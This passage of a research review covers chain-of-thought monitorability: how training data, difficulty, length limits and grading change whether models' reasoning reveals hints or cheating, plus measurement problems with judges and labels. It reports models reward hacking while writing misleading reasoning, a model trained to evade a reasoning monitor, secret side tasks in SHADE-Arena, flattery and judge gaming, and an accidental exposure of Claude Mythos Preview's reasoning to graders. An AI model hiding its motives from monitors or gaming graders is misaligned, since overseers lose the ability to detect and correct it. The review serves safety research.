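Adding instruction-following problems to the other three sets raised the peak g-mean² from 0.542 to 0.633 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.500 for the DeepSeek model. When Xiong and colleagues instead trained the models for 600 steps on the other subjects and then for 600 steps on instruction following alone, the peaks were 0.639 and 0.566. The extra training in the second stage may explain some of the advantage over the mixture, which was only 0.006 for Qwen3-4B.

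Instruction following was less effective alone. The DeepSeek model reached only 0.388 with instruction following alone, compared with 0.420 with the other three subjects combined. Qwen3-4B did better with instruction following alone, reaching 0.603 compared with 0.542.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that instruction following helps because it requires the model to satisfy strict constraints. A model that has to meet several written conditions may learn to return to the prompt and address each one. This is consistent with their finding that monitorability rose with attention to the prompt. The habit would be especially useful in a hint test, because the hint is in the prompt, but it might do less to reveal an influence from elsewhere, such as a bias acquired in training.

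Being good at following instructions did not have the same effect. Among models that had not been trained on instruction-following problems, those that followed instructions better were no more monitorable, and sometimes less. Even among the copies of Qwen3-4B that had been trained on them, skill and monitorability were weakly linked. Training on these problems seems to have changed how the models reasoned, whether or not it made them much better at following instructions.

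### Difficulty and length of the training problems

Xiong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the training problems while keeping the subject the same. They trained the DeepSeek model for 400 steps on three sets of mathematics problems. The easy set contained problems solved in at least half of 16 earlier attempts, the hard set contained those solved in half or fewer, and the medium set was a mixture. The table shows g-mean² after training for each subject of the test questions.

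| Training problems | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Medium | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Hard | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

All three sets consisted of mathematics, yet the average was nearly twice as high after the easy set as after the hard one. The gap was largest on mathematics. A developer who knew only that a model had trained on mathematics would have little idea how transparent its mathematical reasoning would be.

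Xiong and colleagues think the hard problems gave the models too little to learn from. Their training method compares a model's attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, the method has no better ones to reinforce. The model trained on hard problems also performed much worse on ordinary tasks, which supports this explanation.

The limit on response length during training also affects how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit from 4,096 tokens to 8,192, still using mathematics problems and the DeepSeek model, average g-mean² fell from 0.36 to 0.29. On code, it fell from 0.47 to 0.30. The models trained with the higher limit performed slightly better on the tasks. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the higher limit encouraged rambling or repetitive reasoning, which is harder to monitor.

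### Narrower output and better performance

Xiong and colleagues looked at entropy to explain why ordinary training improves monitorability at all. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about what to write next. It equals −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the probability the model gives to each possible next token v. If only two tokens are possible, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 99%. The researchers averaged entropy over every token in a response.

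Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy, because it shifts probability towards text that has worked before. On most tests, the checkpoints with lower entropy had higher g-mean². The correlation was −0.82 for the DeepSeek model on the medical exam questions. Xiong and colleagues conclude that part of the improvement may come from the model settling on a smaller set of reasoning patterns, which are easier for a monitor to follow. This could happen without the model learning anything new about explaining itself. The same process would also account for the poor results on hard problems, where the model had few successful patterns to settle on.

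The evidence for this is only a correlation, and many things change together during training. A stronger test would reduce entropy without training the model on more problems and check whether monitorability still rose. Narrower output also doesn't guarantee transparency, since a model could settle on a pattern that doesn't mention hints. Something like this may have happened when Qwen3-4B was trained on science.

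Better performance doesn't explain the gains either. Scores on ordinary tasks rose in most of the training runs, but their correlation with monitorability varied by model and subject. For the DeepSeek model, it was positive in mathematics and often negative elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, it was negative in mathematics and positive in code. Jia and colleagues likewise found that standard reinforcement learning can increase a model's reward while its chain of thought still under-reports its use of shortcuts.

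The gains may have gone beyond mentioning hints. Xiong and colleagues ran the draft-to-answer test, in which they altered the conclusion of a model's draft and checked whether its answer changed to match. On most tasks, the versions of Qwen3-4B with higher g-mean² also did better on this test. The relationship was less consistent for the DeepSeek model, especially on general knowledge.

### Larger models

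Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer may be a poor guide to the most capable ones. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI then used did not substantially reduce monitorability. GPT-6 Astra's later decline in monitorability may have a different cause. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026) raises the possibility that its pretraining data included many examples of AI developers monitoring chains of thought, although OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability.

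Two studies from October 2026 trained larger models on some tasks and measured monitorability on others. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2. The training problems came from healthcare, mathematics, law, engineering and everyday social situations. Each problem had a plain version and a version that added relevant evidence, a suggested answer, or pressure to underperform or deceive.

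One of their three training methods used only example texts. The researchers gave a copy of the model extra guidance to explain in its chain of thought how it had used or rejected the added material, screened what it wrote, and then fine-tuned the model to write similar text without the guidance. On twelve separate test tasks, a version of g-mean² scaled from 0 to 100 rose by 6 to 9 points for Qwen3.5-4B, 2 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B and 7 to 19 for Mistral, depending on the monitor.

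In one test, the model has to choose the main selling point for a VPN app that is marketed as private but secretly collects data. The prompt warns that downloads, and the model's own promotion, may suffer if it doesn't emphasise privacy. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it had to refuse to deceive people for downloads, but then chose privacy anyway. After fine-tuning, it still chose privacy, but its chain of thought gave the pressure for downloads as the reason. All three monitors then detected the influence every time, after almost always missing it before fine-tuning.

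This is good evidence that models can learn from examples to disclose influences. But the tests used the same four kinds of added material as the training, so they show that disclosure carries over to new tasks without testing whether it extends to new kinds of influence. Scores also fell considerably on some tasks.

Fu and colleagues point out that g-mean² can overstate a monitor's performance. Suppose again that a model gives the hinted answer in 20 runs out of 100 without the hint and in 80 out of 100 with it. A monitor that flags 60 of those 80 answers gets full credit for true positives. But if the hint caused exactly 60 of them, the monitor might have flagged all 20 of the others and only 40, or two thirds, of those the hint caused. Fu and colleagues also calculated a score that assumes this worst case. That score rose in 26 of the 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor,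 so the overall improvement does not depend on the more generous assumption.

The other study, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), used a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers first trained the model on science questions with a length penalty developed by Li and colleagues to shorten its chain of thought. A judging model then rated the reasoning for coverage and legibility on the 0-to-4 scales proposed by Emmons and colleagues, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the two ratings.

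Next, they tried to repair the damage with further training on science questions. The model wrote several chains of thought for each question, each followed by an answer. A chain earned a higher reward if it made its own answer more likely than the other chains did on average. The training concentrated on the least informative chains. A separate constraint discouraged the model from changing which answers follow from a given chain, which made it harder to earn the reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

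| Test questions | Original score | After shortening | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% |

Both the damage and the repair carried over from science to other subjects. The repair worked best on the science test, GPQA-Diamond, where it probably helped that the questions come from the same collection as the training questions. The recovery on MMLU-Pro looks larger as a percentage than it was, because the score had hardly fallen there. In absolute terms, the repair restored about 0.18 points on GPQA-Diamond, 0.06 on AIME and 0.04 on MMLU-Pro.

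The damage from shortening can be reconciled with Xiong and colleagues' finding that a lower length limit made reasoning more monitorable, because the two studies measured different things. Leaving out a step of the working lowers the coverage score, whereas a hint test checks only whether the chain of thought reveals the hint's influence. The studies also put different pressure on the models. A limit affects only responses that would exceed it, while the penalty discouraged longer reasoning even on problems the model could already solve.

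Anwar and colleagues trained on the same collection of science questions with two different rewards. Rewarding brevity lowered the scores, and rewarding chains of thought that made their answers predictable raised them again. The subject of the training data was the same both times, so the opposite effects came from what the training rewarded.

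## The view that grading decides

Training on the same science questions can make a model's reasoning more or less revealing, depending on what earns the reward, so the grading may matter more than the subject. On this view, chains of thought differ between mathematics, coding, computer use and advice mainly because developers grade these tasks differently.

The argument starts from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) uses a common method in which a model makes eight attempts at each problem. Attempt i consists of a chain of thought and an output, and earns a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage Aᵢ is that reward minus the average reward of the eight attempts. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two attempts earn 1 and the other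 six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the two successful attempts each have an advantage of 0.75 and the other six each have an advantage of −0.25.

Training reinforces the chain of thought and the output of high-scoring attempts, even if the grader reads only the output. If attempts that admit to a shortcut score lower than attempts that don't mention it, even for an indirect reason, admissions should become rarer. How much an admission lowers the score depends on whether the grader checks only the answer, judges the whole output or also reads the chain of thought.

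### Automatic checks of the answer

Developers mostly use automatic checks to grade mathematics, coding and many instruction-following problems, so candour in the chain of thought doesn't lower the model's score on these tasks. This kind of training may even make it harder for a model to manipulate its reasoning. OpenAI tracked a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo-3 during reinforcement learning on mathematics and found that its controllability score fell more than tenfold.

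But an automatic check doesn't require the model to use the reasoning it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, scoring each answer by rule. To measure how much the answers causally relied on the reasoning, they cut the chain of thought short, much as Lanham and colleagues had, but after every token. They then averaged how far each cut shifted the probability of the model's eventual answer, using a standard measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence.

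They also measured sufficiency. They deleted the answer from the chain of thought and asked a second model to work it out, once with the question and once without. If the second model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient.

Causal reliance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. In geometry, the model tended to write out concrete calculations, such as the slopes of lines and where they met, and both scores rose. In matrix manipulation, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. The two scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both scores ended up low, a copy of the model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better.

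These results are hard to explain if grading decides how transparent the reasoning is. The kind of grader was the same throughout, yet the chain of thought became more important on some tasks and almost irrelevant on others. The difference seems to depend more on whether the model needed to write out its reasoning to learn the task.

### Checks that reward the wrong thing

Grading has a clearer effect when the check is faulty. Yan and Hewitt trained copies of three models (GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters, GPT-OSS with 120 billion, and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron) on the same tasks and prompts, with either a correct reward or a deliberately wrong one.

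In one task, the model had to answer within a word limit, but the wrong reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model scored two replies that people had liked equally, one written by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model. The correct reward favoured equal scores, and the wrong one favoured 0.9 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. The last task consisted of programming problems with ten tests each, and the wrong reward went to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

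A monitor read the task and the chain of thought, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated aim. The table averages the results over the three models. "Cheating" means producing what the wrong reward favoured.

| Task | Cheating after correct reward | Cheating after wrong reward | Monitor's g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Scoring replies | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
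| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs in which the model cheated. In the word-limit task, models could write three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. Changing only the reward produced chains of thought that would mislead a reader about what the model was going to do.

It is less clear that the wrong reward reduced the models' transparency. Models with the correct reward rarely cheated, so they had little to disclose. In models with the wrong reward, monitorability was low from the start and stayed low as cheating increased. These models learned a new behaviour from the reward, but nothing in the training taught them to describe it. Yan and Hewitt's own explanation is that models reason mainly about information in the prompt, which did not include what the reward favoured.

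The results also varied between tasks, and even between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. In some coding runs, the GPT-OSS models drafted the program in the chain of thought, so the monitor could look for the bug. In other runs with the same task, model and reward, their reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor caught more cheating in coding and the word-limit task, but not in the scoring task, where the chains of thought rarely mentioned which company's model had written a reply.

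Yan and Hewitt then made the reasoning more open without correcting the reward. They asked another model to infer what earned a high reward from a sample of outputs and their rewards. They then trained fresh copies of the original models, including this description in the prompt for half of the attempts and teaching the models to write the same text without it. The share of cheating outputs that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. One chain of thought included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution." The method also caused false alarms, especially in the scoring task, where the monitor began to flag models that had learned from the correct reward. Still, the same wrong reward could evidently produce either open or misleading reasoning, so the grading alone did not determine which.

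### Judges that read the output

Advice, essays and much office work have no answer key. Developers often grade such work with another language model, or with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would like best. A model in training can learn to game these judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training in which scores from an ordinary model judge kept rising while scores from a more reliable judge began to fall. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists a similar trick, in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepts it. The company's system for monitoring training did not reliably catch this trick.

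A judge's score depends on wording and tone, unlike a check on a number, so pressure on the output can also affect the reasoning. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. In some attempts, the model reasons that praise will please the user, and the reply hints at this motive. The judge marks those replies down, and the negative advantage applies to the reasoning as well, so the model becomes less likely to write about flattery, though it could still flatter the user.

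The habit could also carry over more directly, because the same network writes both the reply and the chain of thought. A model that learns to keep certain thoughts out of its replies may start to keep them out of its chain of thought, an effect researchers call spillover. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2025 paper by Drori and colleagues, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, and a 2026 paper by Hadida and colleagues, which reports that spillover can extend to tasks the model did not practise.

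If spillover is strong, we would expect reasoning about advice to be less candid than reasoning about mathematics. This is hard to test on a finished model, because a habit learned from judges of advice could spread to mathematics and reduce candour in both, leaving little difference between them.

### Graders that read the reasoning

Grading pressure is most direct when the grader scores the chain of thought itself. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model's only input is the text, so it can't distinguish real reasoning from post-hoc justification and may reward fluent, confident explanations over accurate ones.

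The best-known warning about this arrangement comes from a coding study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), which examined what happens when training penalises a model for reasoning that a monitor flags. Yan and Hewitt cite it among several papers that found this pressure can make reasoning harder to monitor. The model may learn to hide signs of misbehaviour instead of behaving better.

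Anwar and colleagues later produced an extreme example to test whether they could repair it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. They picked a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. It cheated in 86.3% of its outputs, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of those cases.

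Next, the researchers applied the repair training they also used on shortened reasoning, which rewards informative chains of thought and needs no monitor. Averaged over five runs, cheating fell to 26.6% and the monitor caught 37.4% of what remained. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of the honest outputs, up from 2.9%. These results show that penalties of this kind can lead to severe concealment and that further training can partly reverse it. The starting figures don't measure how often such concealment occurs, because the researchers had deliberately chosen a deceptive version.

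Grading the reasoning is not always harmful. Yu and colleagues added rewards for causal reliance and sufficiency to the usual reward for correct answers. Both properties improved, and accuracy matched ordinary training. The danger seems greatest when the rewards conflict. If a model earns points for cheating on tests but loses them for writing that it will cheat, it can do best by cheating without mentioning it. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2026 paper in which Kaufmann and colleagues found obfuscation under this kind of conflict.

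MacDermott and colleagues compared several incentives in *Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025), including penalties on length and on straying too far from the original model. Xiong and colleagues cite this paper and Baker and colleagues' as evidence that training against a monitor can make reasoning less monitorable. MacDermott and colleagues also tried the opposite incentive, rewarding a model when a monitor judged it correctly. Anwar and colleagues report that the gains were limited and inconsistent, and suspect that the monitor's right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little information about how to change its reasoning.

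Anwar and colleagues' own results on length penalties are the clearest. The damage built up steadily, with a little over half of the loss on competition mathematics coming in the first 100 of 200 training steps. A length penalty is unusual because it puts pressure on the chain of thought without anyone judging the content.

### The exposure of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning

Anthropic says it generally avoids training its models against monitors that read the chain of thought. But in April 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally done something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was using heavily for its own work and had released to a small group of customers. A technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes.

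Anthropic says the affected training episodes all came from computer use through a graphical interface, office-related tasks, and a small set of STEM environments. The 8% is a share of all episodes, and Anthropic does not say what share of computer-use or office episodes was affected. In some cases, the graders that received the reasoning included a preference model. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

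Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It thought the error might plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason about something without writing it down and to keep a secret while writing at length. SHADE-Arena tests secret-keeping by having the model complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the ability to control what the reasoning contains. On a second test, closer to the company's own use of the model, the results were about the same as for an earlier Claude Opus model.

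Neither test isolates the effect of the accident, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessor, which might explain the higher success rate, and the predecessor had been through the same accident. Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model solved them just as well. This suggests that the model was not hiding information in its exact wording, at least in mathematics. But a model could pass this test and still leave its motives out of its written reasoning.

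Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from the model was very low, though higher than for earlier models. It said that this error and others in its processes reflected a standard of rigour that would not be good enough for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate picture of its reasoning, and its safety case did not depend on the chain of thought being complete. It claimed only that if a subject doesn't appear in the text, the model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it. This is the necessity argument again, and a grader's access to the text would not easily undermine it.

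### The dispute over its effects

Letting graders see the reasoning puts pressure on it only if the reasoning changes the score. A program that checks only whether a file is in the right folder or a spreadsheet has the right total will give the same score whatever the chain of thought contains. A preference model, however, might well give a lower score to a model that wrote that it planned to fake a result, even if the preference model's instructions mentioned only the quality of the work. Anthropic has not said how often preference models received the reasoning or how much it changed their scores, so the pressure on computer use and office work could have been anything from negligible to considerable.

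*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the exposure significantly lowers confidence in what the model writes. A monitor relies on models' willingness to say when they intend to misbehave. If training has penalised such statements, their absence is weaker evidence of good intentions, and deliberate misconduct may look like a mistake. Later models that learn from the affected model's transcripts could also inherit its reluctance to state such intentions. Anthropic acknowledges that it begins training with transcripts from earlier models, in a chain that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

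Redwood is also concerned that this had happened before. An earlier, separate error had exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether preventing this was a priority.

Redwood estimates that a check of 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed the larger error. If that error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 random episodes are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood also suggests an automated test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

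Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood doubts that the accidents were the main influence on Anthropic's models. He guesses that these models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because the grading of outputs spills over into the reasoning. He thinks Anthropic's models don't sharply distinguish where to think from where to answer, and sometimes think in the answer. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, he expects the pressure from grading to reduce a model's propensity to write out its reasoning rather than its need to. If so, most of the loss would be on tasks the model could do without writing it out. His guess would be hard to confirm from outside the companies.

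OpenAI has had a similar accident, and its investigation suggests what evidence could settle the Anthropic case. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that a grading model had access to the chain of thought in 1.5% of the GPT-5.4 Thinking episodes it describes. OpenAI found that this access had no measurable effect on the grader's scores. GPT-5.4 Thinking's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on monitorability.

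Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. It still worried about rare statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those episodes, the model could learn to stop mentioning it without visibly changing the average scores. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. It also thought that spillover and training on earlier models' outputs could easily matter more than the accident.

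### Separating the grader from the task

The task, the training data and the grader usually change together. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, while model judges grade responses to requests for advice. If reasoning is less candid in advice, any of the three could be responsible.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training copies of one model on several subjects and using each type of grader in every subject. For mathematics, one copy would be trained with an answer check, another with a judge that reads the solution but has no answer key, and a third with a judge that also reads the chain of thought. Open-ended writing could use an automatic check on something measurable, as Yan and Hewitt did with the word limit. The researchers would then test every copy on every subject with the same monitor, and match the test problems by how much the model needs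 to write to solve them. If grading determines transparency, the results should group by grader. If the training data determine it, the results should group by training subject. If the need for written reasoning determines it, they should group by how much written reasoning the test problems require. With four subjects and three graders, this would take twelve training runs, or 36 with three repeats of each. Repeats would be essential, given how much Yan and Hewitt's coding results varied by chance.

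No one appears to have published the full experiment, but several studies have done parts of it. Xiong and colleagues varied the training subject, and Yu and colleagues varied the task. Both groups kept the same type of reward and found large differences. Yan and Hewitt kept the task the same and changed the reward, but only between a correct automatic score and a wrong one. Grading can therefore change how revealing a chain of thought is within a single task, but its effect is not the same on every task.

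The Mythos Preview error is a kind of natural experiment, since it exposed the model's reasoning to graders in computer use and office work but in few other areas. Anthropic could compare how transparent the reasoning was in those areas and in coding, before and after the affected training. If transparency fell only in the exposed areas, that would be good evidence that grading caused the drop. An equal drop everywhere would be harder to interpret, because less transparent reasoning could have spread from the exposed areas or the drop could have had another cause.

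## The view that the tests create much of the difference

A fourth view is that much of the gap between two domains' scores comes from differences in how they are tested, and would shrink if the tests matched. Researchers rarely measure mathematics, coding, computer use and advice in the same way. They use different hints and answer formats, and their judges may understand one subject better than another. The other three explanations, based on the need for written reasoning, the training data and the grading, all depend on the chains of thought themselves differing between domains.

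### Different hints and answer formats

Xiong and colleagues compared g-mean² across the checkpoints of their training runs. Scores on science, code and general knowledge were strongly correlated, so a checkpoint that was easy to monitor in one of these subjects was usually easy to monitor in the others. The researchers suggest that a shared factor may underlie all three. Mathematics scores were less strongly correlated with those in the other subjects.

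Mathematics also had the most distinctive test. The science, code and general-knowledge questions were multiple choice, with three types of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, validation code that gave away the expected answer, and a note saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. One mathematics benchmark, AMC12, used the same format and hints. The other two, MATH-500 and AIME, asked for free-form answers. Their hints pointed to a plausible mistake written by another model, which the prompt described as bought on the dark web or placed in a code comment or configuration file. Xiong and colleagues think these differences probably explain why mathematics differs from the other subjects. Correlating AMC12 alone with the other subjects would be a simple check.

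The choice of hint can strongly affect how transparent a model looks. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models the same 498 multiple-choice questions with several types of hint. When Qwen3.5-27B switched to the hinted answer, it acknowledged the hint 96.4% of the time if the hint described the grading system, but 24.2% of the time if the hint cited a professor. If one study had tested coding with the grading hint and another had tested advice with the professor hint, this model would have looked about four times as transparent in coding.

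The answer format also affects the score. Suppose 80% of runs with a hint end in the hinted answer, and a monitor flags 60% of those runs. On a free-form problem, the model would almost never have produced that wrong answer without the hint, so the hint caused nearly all of the hinted answers, and the monitor's true-positive rate is 0.60. On a multiple-choice question, the model might have picked the hinted option 20% of the time anyway. The hint then caused only three quarters of the hinted answers, and the same monitor's true-positive rate is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

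That 0.80 is the generous estimate that Fu and colleagues warn about. Their worst-case estimate for the same example is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.75, or about 0.47. The two estimates can move in opposite directions. After one kind of training, Qwen3.5-4B's score on logic problems rose by 12.45 points under the generous estimate and fell by 6.22 points under the worst-case estimate.

Hint tests also discard questions on which the hint has too little effect, so each domain's score depends on the questions that remain. For three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, one such filter keeps about 16% of GPQA's science questions but only 3% to 5% of MATH problems. The remaining questions are probably not typical of their domain, because a model is less likely to follow a hint when its confidence in its answer is high.

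### High scores without reliance on the reasoning

Xiong and colleagues also warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model scores well because it attends closely to the prompt. Their evidence comes from attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it produces each new one. They averaged these weights over all layers. Checkpoints with higher g-mean² gave more weight to the prompt when producing both the reasoning and the answer, and tended to give less weight to the reasoning when producing the answer.

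A model could therefore mention the hint in its reasoning and then take its answer straight from the prompt. It would pass the hint test even though its reasoning had not produced the answer. If prompts in one domain contain more of what the model needs, that domain might score higher for this reason alone.

The draft-to-answer test avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Its results mostly agreed with g-mean² for Qwen3-4B. They agreed less consistently for the smaller DeepSeek model, although they agreed well on AMC12. Xiong and colleagues conclude that g-mean² is a reasonable proxy for faithfulness on most reasoning tasks, but they want more work on how robust it is.

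This is consistent with the attention results, since attention weights don't measure how much a token changes the answer. But some of the worry remains, because a larger model wrote the drafts for three of the five benchmarks.

Other comparisons suggest that agreement between tests depends on whether they intervene in the same way. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored the same interventions with three metrics, and every pair of metrics had a correlation of at least 0.67. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared its measure with others that intervene differently and found correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30 for one model on LogiQA.

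Jia and colleagues tested several measures on two models. They expected a particular ranking, based on how openly each model acknowledged influences on its answers. One measure of necessity ranked the models in the opposite order. Another was unreliable when the model was nearly certain of its output, which could distort comparisons between easy and hard subjects.

### Judges that disagree about the same text

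Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, had three automated judges read the chains of thought from the same 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to a hinted answer. The first judge searched for 38 word patterns. The second ran the same search but passed any case without a match to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the share of cases each judge counted as faithful.

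| Hint | Word search | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

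The judges disagreed most about the hint in which a professor suggests an answer. In a typical chain of thought, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, then writes that careful analysis also leads to B. The word search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the hint. Sonnet does not, because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental. The search and panel found the text faithful when Sonnet did not in 883 cases with this hint, and the reverse happened in two.

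Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems closer to faithfulness, because the model gave a different answer before it saw the hint, which makes its claim to have reached B independently doubtful. But a monitor that only needs a warning could still use the mention of the hint.

The choice of judge also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 according to the search and panel, and seventh according to Sonnet. Young had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate.

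A judge may also be better at some subjects than others. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models assess DeepSeek-14B's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". It matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Two people given the same material agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's kappa with either person was about 0.15.

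Across three models, the jury caught only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, all three jurors accepted a claim that hidden null characters would cause a program to overflow its memory, although the functions all stop at the same null character. With a stricter rubric, the jury rejected almost everything. A poor score on code may therefore mean that the judge can't follow the code, even if the chain of thought is clear.

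Judges have different problems with mathematics. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, planted one illogical step in each of 450 correct solutions. When three language models saw the altered step and the steps before it, they rejected the altered step 83% to 95% of the time. When they saw the whole solution, they identified the altered step only 56% to 68% of the time, and they reported errors in 40% to 55% of solutions that had none. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors in the simpler test but was the worst at locating them in whole solutions.

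Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked for ratings on the 0-to-4 coverage scale proposed by Emmons and colleagues. Average ratings stayed around 3 even with 70% of the middle steps missing. A high coverage score in mathematics may therefore show only that the text reads smoothly.

Even with the same judge and the same text, the result can depend on the threshold researchers set for a positive verdict. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks to find out what a monitor misses when it reads a chain of thought. In one, GPT-5.2 had to predict whether Qwen3-32B, partway through a mathematics puzzle, would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. GPT-5.2 gave each case a score, and the researchers set the threshold for counting that score as a predicted stop. The monitor predicted a stop in 76% of cases when the threshold was chosen on other mathematics puzzles, and in 93% of the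 same cases when it was chosen on chemistry questions. Qwen3-32B actually stopped within 100 tokens in 50% of them.

A classifier based only on word frequencies did much better than GPT-5.2 at this task, so the text contained useful evidence that the monitor missed. On six of the nine tasks, the best method was either this kind of classifier or a probe of the model's activations. So a low score from a language-model monitor is weak evidence that a chain of thought is uninformative.

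### Labels that rest on judgement

A monitor's score is only as reliable as the labels researchers use to grade the monitor. Some properties are much easier to label than others, and which ones are easy to label varies by domain.

| Task domain | Fairly certain label | Label that needs a judgement or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether the answer is correct | Whether a hint caused a particular answer |
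| Coding | Whether the program passes the tests | Whether the model cheated to pass them |
| Computer use | Whether a forbidden action took place | Whether the model took it deliberately |
| Advice | Whether the reply sides with the user | Whether it does so to please the user |

Some mathematics problems, such as repeatedly applying a fixed rule to 22 until the result is 1, have only one practical route to the answer. Researchers can list the intermediate numbers and check that the chain of thought contains them. This works less well on harder problems, because a model may find a valid route that nobody listed, and the test would wrongly mark its reasoning as uninformative. Such tests also can't measure false alarms, because when the answer is wrong, researchers can't tell whether the model tried a listed route and made a mistake.

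Some coding tests in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* can mislabel a legitimate program as cheating. These tests set a supposedly impossible limit on a program's length by shrinking the length of a reference solution, and count any program that passes as cheating. In one case, the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a working program of 93 characters, so a monitor that correctly reported no cheating would be marked wrong.

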